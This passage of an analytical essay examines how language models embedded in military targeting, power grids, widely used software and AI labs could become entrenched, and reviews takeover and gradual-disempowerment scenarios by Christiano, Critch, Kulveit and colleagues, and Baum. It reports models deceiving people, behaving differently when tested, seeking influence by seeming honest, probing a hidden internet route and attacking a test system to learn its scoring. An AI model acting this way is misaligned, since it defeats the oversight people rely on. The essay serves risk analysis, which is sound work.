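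General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. A model could still influence a president's decision whether to launch nuclear weapons by summarising the intelligence behind it. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it and briefing the president use up much of that time. With a few minutes left, the president may have no way to check the summary.

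The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem in 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he knew from other sources that a real attack would probably involve many more. If one model had written the warning, the background briefing and the list of options, an officer in his position might have had nothing independent to compare them with.

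A smaller case from 2026 shows how mistaken advice can reach commanders. According to Torpey, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely indicated a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* covers a CNN report whose sources said the military came close to intercepting the ship. The headline overstates the event, since the interception didn't happen and might not have led to war. Even so, an answer from a chatbot with no military tools nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

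### Control of a power grid

A power grid can fail faster than any person can respond. On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, for reasons unrelated to language models. Operators restored nearly all the power by the next morning. A blackout of that length can cost billions and kill some people, but it falls below the higher threshold. A blackout that damaged many large transformers could be catastrophic, because replacements can take more than a year to arrive.

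Power grids have a stronger independent safeguard than military target lists do. Protective relays disconnect a line or generator when current or voltage goes outside safe limits, whatever commands the control room's software sends. They protect equipment well, but a series of disconnections can spread a blackout. A model that controlled ordinary switching would be much less dangerous than one that could also change the relays' settings.

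Most publicly known uses of AI on power grids are in forecasting and planning. In 2025, for example, PJM, the largest US grid operator, began working with Google on software to speed up the processing of applications from new power plants. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries advised that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial control systems. That guidance isn't binding, and the EU's high-risk rules for critical infrastructure won't apply until December 2027. For now, a language model that helps plan a grid isn't in a role where it could cause a catastrophe, but it could come closer to one if operators began to carry out its switching plans without checking them.

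### Software that millions of systems use

Some programs run on so many machines that whoever maintains them can affect hospitals, banks and airports at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the damage had already happened, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

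A deliberate fault could spread further before anyone noticed it. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024 the attacker added a hidden way into computers that used the tool. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered this backdoor because logins took half a second longer than usual. It had not yet reached most systems, since many do not get new versions immediately.

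Coding agents already write and publish software. VentureBeat surveyed changes that go live without a person's approval, but the survey doesn't show whether any of that software was as widely used as XZ Utils. Most formal limits on AI-written contributions are rules set by individual projects. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned such contributions in 2024, while other projects accept them if a person takes responsibility.

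An agent that only proposes changes to a widely used program isn't in a role where it could cause a catastrophe, as long as someone else reads the changes. An agent that can approve and release its own changes could be in such a role, especially if users install updates automatically. Releasing updates to a small share of machines first makes the role much less dangerous, because it limits the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it.

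### AI research inside a laboratory

A research agent at an AI company might write training code, choose training data or run the tests used to decide whether a model is safe. These actions don't hurt anyone directly, but a hidden fault in the training data could pass into a new model, which might then take over work at thousands of organisations. An agent that weakened the tests could let the fault through even if the agent had not caused it.

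The harm would take weeks or months to occur, so there is time to prevent it. The laboratory can also delete a bad model before release. But the fault is hard to notice, particularly if the same model writes the code, reviews it and summarises the results for hurried staff. Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, makes the fault even harder to notice.

Anthropic's leaders said in 2025 that Claude already wrote most of the company's code. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The control failures described earlier happened at OpenAI while models were in training or testing, before any of them had formal authority over research.

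Most formal limits on using models to automate AI research come from the companies that develop them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats fully automated AI research as a critical threshold, at which the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached that threshold. Outside assessors would be a more independent check if they could see the research agents' records and had the power to delay a release.

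### Thousands of small roles

The accounts office's agent can't cause a catastrophe by itself, but many other companies may use the same model for similar work. Suppose 50,000 companies each let it pay out £1 million a day. A shared fault that affected every payment for five days would misdirect £250 billion. Banks could recover some of that, but many companies might fail while waiting for the money.

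The harm depends on whether the agents fail together. Suppose 50,000 companies each use an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on any given day, which averages 50 failures a day. If the failures are independent, about 50 companies have one each day and the banks can cope. If all failures share one cause, no agent fails on most days, but about once every three years all 50,000 fail at once.

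Each company can stop only its own agent, but the provider can stop them all. That is a better means of shutdown than most of the single roles have, but using it would leave 50,000 companies unable to pay their bills. If the model has open weights, no one can stop all the agents at once.

Regulators mostly assess uses one at a time, so they can easily miss this combined role. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering it. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, it can consider the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. That threshold doesn't measure what customers let the model do or how many people use it within each customer. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so changing the model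 there could alter the advice that many units receive on the same day.

### How authority widens

Most organisations would give a new model a role like these gradually. An accounts office, for example, might first let its model pay bills under £500. After six months without trouble, the manager raises the limit to £5,000 and asks a clerk to check one payment in ten. A year later the clerk leaves, and no one else knows how to check the payments.

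Less checking can also make the agent's record look better. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong and a clerk catches every error in the payments he checks. He will find ten errors if he checks all of 1,000 payments, but only about one if he checks a tenth of them. The manager then sees a 90% fall in known errors and has a reason to reduce checking again, even though the agent is no more accurate than before.

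Maven's history fits part of this pattern. It began by sorting footage and later recommended targets. While its use grew, the number of people reviewing the risk to civilians fell. That drop came from a political decision, not from Maven's good record. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration sidelined a Pentagon plan to prevent civilian deaths.

Palantir and the Pentagon responded to the error at Minab by adding more AI. Palantir built features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. The Pentagon announced a programme for AI agents, according to The Decoder. Both could prevent similar errors, but they could also lead reviewers to believe that the software has already done the checking, as some staff seem to have believed in February. People familiar with Palantir's plans told Albergotti that the company expects language models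 to do more of the planning, possibly including autonomous targeting decisions, though the models were not yet capable of it.

Managers can also pressure staff to use a model. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, and a rule like this probably does little harm in an office that writes reports. But it also makes it harder to find anyone who still does the work without AI.

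Some deployments limit how far a model's role can expand. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal now offers ChatGPT for work such as planning, logistics and administration. One official complained that the portal had no API and that it was impossible to build agents on it. Such limits are inconvenient, but they prevent a model from gaining authority over other work because it has drafted documents well.

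### A thousand cases without a failure

Suppose a model has handled 1,000 cases without a serious failure, and its manager takes this as proof that it is safe. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that gives this result 5% of the time:

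(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a model has handled n cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A record of 1,000 such cases therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, though the true rate could be far lower. At ten decisions a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about eleven failures a year. An accounts office might accept this, but it would be intolerable if each failure could start a war.

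| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free cases needed | Time at 300 cases per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 333 | about 1,000 | less than four days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 40 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 40,000 years |

A widely used model can accumulate three million cases in a day across all its customers, but those cases count as evidence of reliability only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Most of them are also ordinary requests, and processing a million invoices correctly is little evidence of how the model would summarise a missile warning. The count should start again with each new version, since updates can change how a model behaves. If the model can tell an ordinary day from a crisis or a test, its behaviour on ordinary days may be a poor guide to how it behaves in those other situations.

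People don't have such records either. No president has handled a thousand nuclear alerts. Governments trust people in these roles partly for other reasons, such as long experience of how people behave and the requirement that several of them usually act together. A failure by one officer also doesn't mean that every other officer will fail in the same way, a protection that copies of a model lack.

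### How regulated fields grant authority

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have long known that a clean record is not enough to show that a system is safe. Demonstrating a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on a single computer. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could never establish such a rate for software.

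Aviation regulators require evidence about how software works. For the most critical programs, manufacturers must trace every line of code to a written requirement and test each condition in every decision the code makes. Nuclear plants have separate shutdown systems that work even if the main controls fail. Current language models can't meet the aviation standard, because nobody can trace their billions of parameters to requirements. A long record of satisfied users wouldn't get a chatbot certified to fly a plane, which is good evidence against the view that models will drift into every dangerous role.

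However, these rules cover equipment and functions, and much of the work around them needs no certificate. Pacific Gas and Electric began introducing generative AI at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, in late 2024 to help staff search its documents. The tool doesn't control the reactor, and finding a manual faster may well make the plant safer. If engineers later followed the tool's summaries instead of reading the manuals, the tool could influence maintenance without the approval that a control system needs.

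The same gap exists in Maven, where the consequences are already lethal. A missile's guidance software has to pass extensive tests before anyone fires the missile, but those tests cannot show whether the coordinates it receives belong to a naval base or a school. An approval process for the whole decision would have to test the target list and its reviewers as strictly as the missile.

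## Scenarios in which embedded models lead to catastrophe

A model can hold a dangerous role for years without doing any harm. Several writers have described how the ordinary adoption of useful software might eventually lead to people losing control of their economies, governments or armies. They wrote these scenarios to explain a mechanism, and none is likely to come true in every detail. The most useful part of each is the point at which people can no longer correct a mistake.

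### Getting what people measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a slow failure and a sudden one, and expected the two to interact. He doubted the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

The slow failure starts because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign can train a system by trial and error to win votes, which it can count, but not to help someone decide how to vote, because nobody can score that result soon afterwards. Reported crime is likewise easier to measure than actual crime. Organisations already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano argues that machine learning will increase this advantage because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

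In one scenario, AI systems that pursue measurable goals get good results at first, but the measures later stop reflecting what people wanted. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints ends up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. People notice, improve the measures and add restrictions. But as the systems become more complex, people can no longer make these repairs unaided, so they hand the job to AI systems with measurable goals of their own. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple targets work against any large reform.

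The invoice agent that stops querying suppliers because queries delay payment is a small example. An office can fix this by also scoring the agent on the overpayments that an auditor finds. In Christiano's scenario, the auditor is another model, whose own score improves when it reports fewer problems.

There is no clear moment when people agree that they have lost control. Many sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. This can happen even if no model seeks power, because the models pursue targets that people set, and those targets are poor substitutes for what people care about.

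People do sometimes repair bad targets. YouTube's recommendation system once maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. Christiano accepts that such repairs will work for a while, so the disagreement is about whether people will keep understanding these systems well enough to make them. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives three reasons to doubt that they will. The systems will have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they will think faster. Someone who deploys a model today often has to understand the work quite well, but AI may take over that step too. This last point is the least certain of the three, and an audience member objected to it at once.

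### Systems that seek influence

The sudden failure begins in training, when developers keep the versions of a model that score well. One version might aim only to do its task, while another aims to gain influence and does the task well as a way to get it. Both would score equally well, so developers couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce models that seek influence. One reason to worry is that influence is useful for many goals, while only a narrow range of goals matches what the developers intended. On the other hand, training changes a model gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

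Testing could make the problem worse. If developers give more authority to models that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a model that seeks authority. The testers need to understand more than the model does, and any models they come to rely on for testing could have the same fault.

For years such systems gain influence by being useful. Some fail visibly, for instance when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People fix these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile they rely on automation more and more, until they could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which much of it fails at once. From then on, systems that seek influence can gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued good behaviour.

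Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which puts others in conditions they were not trained for, and those fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. The feedback gain has risen above 1. A cascade like this could happen without any influence-seeking model, but in that case people could rebuild afterward. In Christiano's scenario, they are left with powerful systems that they probably can't remove.

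There may be no visible disaster. A general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it, and an attempt to regain control could fail for the same reason.

Christiano described the point of no return in more detail on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the system as a whole could also stop them from taking it back. Only the second obstacle requires models that resist, since people can become dependent on entirely obedient ones.

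Carl Shulman, a researcher, objected in a comment that the original post misled readers into thinking the scenarios involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had understated how bad the end would be, but stood by the example of the ignored order. He thought failure would come before an AI-controlled army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. Another commenter, Wei Dai, listed different routes to disaster, such as persuasion so effective that it leaves people unable to think sensibly, and warned that one vivid story can make people overlook the others. Christiano replied that some of these would make his scenarios worse and that others were separate problems.

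Shulman also suggested that the slow failure is unstable, because people who have fairly trustworthy AI will use it to repair the bad targets, while people who have lost the power to repair them will soon lose control almost completely. That seems right, and it means the slow failure is dangerous mainly because it can lead to the sudden one. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

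### Companies that trade with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a catastrophe that no single company or model causes. It begins when technology firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly deal with one another, and together they eventually cover materials, construction, property and electricity. Critch calls this network the "production web". It can soon run without inputs from outside companies.

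Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to inspect. The public gets cheap, plentiful goods. Courts see falling prices and find no harm to consumers, while company boards can't tell whether their own businesses are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

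Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries give way. Stopping the web would then mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Each version ends the same way because competition pushes every company in the same direction. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group.

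An accounts office could face this pressure on a small scale. Suppose a supplier offers 2% off to customers whose agents can agree a price within a minute. An office that spends £10 million a year with that supplier would give up £200,000 by making its agent wait for a clerk's approval. If its competitors take the discount, the office will probably take it too, and the supplier may then stop employing people who can answer a call. Making one company's agent safer would not remove that pressure, so Critch wants agreements that reduce competition over speed, as well as better models.

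Readers of the post asked why companies whose AI really served their shareholders would behave like this. They argued that such a company could grow as fast as its competitors and still pay its owners, who would spend the money on food if food became scarce. They added that an honest automated chief executive could tell the board what was happening. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Regular meetings keep the executive aligned with the board's wishes, but they slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop consulting them. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

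The reply explains how boards could lose control better than it explains why everyone dies. Keeping people alive would take very little of a rich automated economy's resources. Critch accepts this for the long run but argues that companies with no concern for people could still win early on, when small differences in speed matter most. The story's ending also requires machines that can mine, build and repair almost everything. Few organisations yet use even software agents widely in manufacturing. The loss of oversight in the middle of the story is much closer to present practice, because firms already let some agents change live systems without a person's approval.

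### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI improved only in small steps and no model ever tried to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. The paper suggests that this second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

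In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does most of the work, wages stop reaching households, and companies have less reason to make what households want. Firms that supervise their AI closely lose business to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which makes it more likely that AI will have to do them.

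The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 500 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 15%. Total wages rise from 60 to 75, so workers are richer but have a much smaller say in what the economy produces. If their share fell to 6%, wages would drop to 30, and demand from AI companies might make land and energy too expensive for them.

A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If models write, choose and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, calls this a great point. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that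 appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

Governments, too, have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil instead of taxes on their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not refuse. Laws that models write and interpret could become too complicated for citizens to use without a model's help.

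Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can damage one another as easily as they can keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but the government no longer needs their taxes and they now depend on its payments. If it restricts manipulative AI content to protect culture, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more power over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever has shaped their opinions.

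People gradually lose the power to correct the system as they run out of things to withhold, such as their labour, taxes and military service, and there is no single moment when it becomes too late. This loss of power can happen even if every model follows its instructions.

The main criticism is that some people would probably stay in charge. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post, *Gradual disempowerment*, thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with more straightforwardly misaligned AI, than to be lost by everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept in the paper that a small group could gain power, but argue that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for even its owners to supervise. They also cite the English landowners who were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The critic's version needs fewer assumptions, since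 owners have a strong reason to keep control of something so valuable. But the two outcomes could be equally bad for a citizen whom the state no longer needs.

### Obedient models in government and the armed forces

Two accounts from the summer of 2025 apply this reasoning to models that gain political influence through normal use. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) assumes that people can still switch the models off. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, makes a similar case in an August 2025 interview with Wilbin about what happens if every AI does exactly what it is told.

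In government, the path to catastrophe could be undramatic. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to write them, and later what the existing laws mean. Elections continue and ministers still sign the bills. Departments save money, and services may improve. But a minister who wants to reject the advice has fewer officials who can prepare an alternative, and reviewing the advice may require another model.

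An off switch doesn't remove an organization's dependence on a model. Suppose a ministry uses a model to decide two million benefit claims a month and has kept enough staff to decide 100,000. It can stop the model in seconds, but 95% of the claimants would then wait for their money. The more harm a shutdown would do, the more probable the danger must be to justify one, so the ministry may leave the model running even if it suspects the model is dangerous.

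Armies have an additional reason to hand over decisions: each fears that its rivals will do so first. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes one way this could happen, in a world where society handles AI more competently than the author expects. Defence contractors use machine learning to design drones, and the US Defense Department uses it to decide what to buy. Each purchase makes sense if the other side is making the same one. Officials expect automated systems to command the drones in battle, because people couldn't follow a fight between machines.

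Critch describes a faster military failure, the "flash war". Two hostile countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons. In the first version, the system is set to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the second, officers must launch the weapons, but they have orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so the same malfunction has the same result. Unlike Stanislav Petrov in 1983, these officers have no other information to check the warning against.

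Neither version needs a misaligned model. More accurate detection would help, but Critch points out that the danger also comes from the two countries' distrust and their reliance on threats. The United States and China have pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would rule out the first version but not the second.

### Baum's risk analysis

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) listed what a takeover might require and compared the list with the models of the time to assess whether they could take over. Baum defines a takeover catastrophe as one in which AI systems gain so much control that people can't shut them down, and then use that control in a way that kills most people or does comparable harm.

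Baum distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. One is a rapid takeover, in which a single system greatly increases its own abilities, perhaps by rewriting its code or seizing computers, and defeats everyone who tries to stop it. His example is a language model that turns the world's resources into a factory for choosing better tokens.

In a gradual takeover, people let many connected systems run more and more of the economy, including industry, infrastructure and the military. This is very profitable at first, but later people can't remove the automation "without significant systems failures and suffering". They lose oversight, the models become more erratic, and people can no longer get the resources they need to survive. Of all these scenarios, this second route is the most similar to the accounts office's dependence, and it doesn't require a model that plans anything.

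Baum lists seven characteristics that could matter.

| Characteristic | What the AI can do | Baum's view of models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Intelligence amplification | Improve its own abilities, for example by copying itself or changing its code | Possible in narrow fields |
| C2. Strategizing | Plan for distant goals against intelligent opponents | A major weakness |
| C3. Social manipulation | Get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not | Some ability, limited by false or irrelevant output |
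| C4. Hacking | Exploit security flaws to pursue its own goals | A useful tool for human hackers |
| C5. Technology research | Create new technology to overcome human resistance | A useful tool for scientists |
| C6. Economic productivity | Earn resources or make human workers unnecessary | Promising but uncertain |
| C7. Dangerous goals | Pursue aims that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

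The risk is then:

R = T(C1, …, C6) × K(C7)

The risk of a takeover catastrophe is T × K, where T is the probability that the AI is able to take over and K is the probability of a takeover catastrophe if it is able. Baum gives no numbers, but in a made-up example where T is 1% and K is 30%, the risk is 0.3%. If better planning and hacking raise T to 10% and K stays the same, the risk rises to 3%.

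K may change, though. Baum suggests that a model with no real understanding of the world might never aim to control it, which would make K low. But such a model probably couldn't take over anyway, so its low K is little evidence that K would be low for a more capable model.

Baum judged T to be low for the models of 2024, "perhaps very low". He didn't put it at zero, because the models might have had undiscovered abilities or been hiding some, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires.

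The formula suits the rapid route better than the gradual one. Baum took the first six characteristics from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of what a single system would need, and he warns that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In a gradual takeover, people supply much of the ability. For example, a model doesn't need to hack a bank that has already given it access to the payment system. T therefore depends on a model's role as well as its skills, and estimating it from skills alone will give too low a value.

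### The seven characteristics in 2026

Baum's evidence on intelligence amplification (C1) came from models that wrote their own practice questions, including a million programming problems, and improved by training on the answers. He said it would be far more worrying if existing models did most of the work on new ones. Anthropic's leaders said in 2025 that Claude wrote most of the company's code, so part of that condition has been met. People still provide the computers and decide which models to train. The incidents at OpenAI show models getting around limits on their access, but not increasing their own abilities without permission.

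Strategizing (C2) has changed most. In 2024 Baum pointed out that GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied organised their own attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the OpenAI research model that 罗 describes tested its hidden route to the internet before relying on it. Planning is no longer an obvious weakness, but the defenders in July weren't expecting the agents. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found in models would also seriously hamper a plan with hundreds of steps. There is still no good evidence that a model has carried out a secret plan for months against people who were looking for it.

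The evidence on social manipulation (C3) was already fairly strong. In one test, GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Ray reports deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that better models can still deceive. The protests over GPT-4o also showed that users can get a company to bring a model back, although nothing suggests that the model was trying to make this happen. Evidence is lacking that a model can steer a ministry for years, which is much harder than persuading a person in one conversation.

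On hacking (C4), Baum distinguished between helping a human attacker and attacking without one. The agents in July did the latter, so Baum's description of models as tools for human hackers is out of date. However, a cybersecurity test had made suitable tools available to the agents, and a takeover would require far more than one break-in.

The same is true of technology research (C5). Baum's examples in 2024 included Galactica, a model that invented false science, but models now produce original results in mathematics and computer science with little human help. A new weapon or surveillance system would also need materials, factories and physical experiments. A model could direct such work only if people gave it control of a laboratory or followed its instructions.

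Economic productivity (C6) has grown unevenly. The McKinsey and ONS surveys show that large companies are expanding their use of agents, but few firms use AI extensively. Models can do paid work and can move money with the payment tools that Stein counted. The gradual route would eventually require the economy to run without people, which it still can't do.

Dangerous goals (C7) are the hardest to assess. Baum reasoned that a model trained to choose tokens might seek the whole world's resources to do so, but nothing observed in 2026 looks like this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly did wrong, but mainly to find out how their test was scored. A model willing to break rules for a better score is a poor choice for a powerful role, even if it does not seek power over people.

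### Which of Baum's conclusions still hold

Baum's main finding was that models fall far short of the abilities a takeover might need. This is no longer true of planning and hacking, but it is still true of world takeover as a whole, because no model has shown that it can keep control of anything important against determined opposition.

His reasons for expecting progress to stall have also weakened, because models have kept improving. He thought that deep learning, the method behind language models, might have fundamental limits. He also cited a forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2026, though he acknowledged that models might get around this by generating their own training data.

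Baum's advice has lasted better. He recommended watching for increases in the seven characteristics and keeping stronger measures in reserve until they appeared. Several have now increased, so by his rule the case for stronger measures is better than it was in 2024. One measure he mentions is halting research until a danger has been resolved, which OpenAI did for eleven days in September. He was much more wary of a worldwide ban enforced by air strikes on data centres because it could lead to war between nuclear powers, and that objection still holds as strongly as it did then.

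Baum also suspected that language models would be most dangerous as parts of larger systems. His examples were a language model combined with planning software to play the strategy game Diplomacy, one that called on a library of other AI models, and one connected to chemistry software. He imagined that the language model might handle persuasion while other kinds of AI did the planning. In today's agents, one model often does both, and the rest is ordinary software that runs its tools. Baum was right about the larger system, but it turned out to be simpler to build than he expected. Tests of a model on its own can therefore miss much of what it could do in a company or an army.

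### Telling the scenarios from ordinary growth

Most of these scenarios look like success for a long time, with profits rising, services getting cheaper and complaints falling. The table therefore gives, for each scenario, an early sign that ordinary growth would be less likely to produce. Kulveit et al. and Baum proposed measures of this kind, and the other signs are inferences from how each scenario works.

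| Scenario | Loop | Does it need a misaligned model? | Speed | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow failure | Better scores lead people to rely more on the same measures | No, poor targets are enough | Slow | Scores improve while independent checks get worse |
| Christiano, sudden failure | Good behaviour earns more influence, then each failure sets off others | Yes | Slow build-up, rapid collapse | Models behave worse when they think nobody is checking |
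| Critch, production web | Faster companies win and trade more with one another | Disputed | Years, or less than two in a fast version | Automated companies' sales to one another far outgrow their sales to people |
| Critch, flash war | Each country answers a threat with a threat | No, a malfunction is enough | Very fast | Officers in exercises act on a warning without a second source |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Lost influence in the economy, culture or the state weakens the other two | No | Gradual | AI systems make more major decisions and spend more without supervision |
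| Baum, rapid takeover | A system improves itself and uses the gain to improve further | Yes | Rapid | A model obtains computing power without permission |
| Baum, gradual takeover | More automation makes automation harder to remove | No, erratic behaviour is enough | Gradual | Staff can no longer do urgent work in a drill without the model |

Some of these signs would be easier to act on than others. An unauthorised use of computing power is a definite event that a company can investigate the same day. If the share of major decisions made by AI rose slowly, there would be no clear point at which to stop. Nobody knows how large that share could get before people lost control, and Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds as a question for research.

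A direct test of whether people still control a system is to give an order that conflicts with its targets. The board of an automated company could order the company to drop a profitable contract, and a minister could ask officials to prepare a budget without the model's advice. If the company keeps the contract, or the officials can't produce a budget, the people in charge have lost some of their control, even if every figure in the annual report has improved.

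## The argument from entrenchment to catastrophe, tested premise by premise

An organisation could fail such a test and still be a long way from a catastrophe. For today's deployments to end in one through entrenchment, five things would have to be true:

1. Society will come to depend on language models for work that it cannot suspend.
2. That position will be hard to reverse.
3. Feedback will carry some model, or a set of similar models, into a catastrophe-capable role faster than checks on models improve.
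4. A model in that role will at some point act catastrophically, because of misalignment, an error that many copies share, or capture by an attacker.
5. People will not withdraw it in time.

Each published scenario relies on some of these premises, though none includes all five explicitly. If any premise is false, catastrophe can't happen in this way, but it may still happen in a similar one.

### Dependence on a normal technology

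Outages have shown that people already depend on models for some of their work, but most of that work can wait. The first premise is about urgent work, such as dispatching ambulances or settling payments between banks, and there is little evidence so far that language models do such work on their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the best-known reason to expect this to change slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products that use it, and the spread of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate this with programming. The language model is the invention and a code editor that uses it is the product. Individuals then make simple apps with the editor, and software tailored to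 each person may come much later.

Each stage has its own pace, and the last is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories around electricity, which took decades. Adoption is even slower in safety-critical work. One of the essay's examples is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add more delay.

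Many people took an interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two clarify that their argument never depended on models being weak, because hospitals and power companies could still take years to adopt models that improved quickly. The surveys fit this so far, since few British firms used AI extensively in mid-2026, although models were far better than in 2023.

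*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. It argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow start is weak evidence of what follows.

The history of electricity also supports the premise. Electricity took decades to reach most factories and homes, yet no modern city could do without it for a week. Slow adoption gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't prevent dependence. Some critical fields have also adopted AI faster than hospitals have. The US military was using Claude in a war within a year and a half of adding it to Maven. The premise is probably true of some important work in the long run, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is mainly about timing.

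### Leaving one model and leaving them all

The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude suggests that entrenchment is hard to reverse, while the rapid turnover of models on OpenRouter suggests the opposite.

Both cases involve switching from one model to another, which is enough if the danger lies in one version or provider. If all the leading models had the same fault, people would have to go back to doing the work themselves or to older software. There seems to be no example of a large organisation doing that after coming to rely on language models.

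How quickly people could rebuild lost skills depends on the work. The accounts office's temporary clerks learned to match invoices in only ten days, but a country that had stopped training radiologists would need years to replace them, and experienced radiologists to teach the new ones. The premise is much more plausible for work that takes years to learn and can't stop in the meantime than for office work in general.

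### Can checks keep up?

The third premise claims that feedback gives models more authority and that their authority grows faster than people's ability to check the models.

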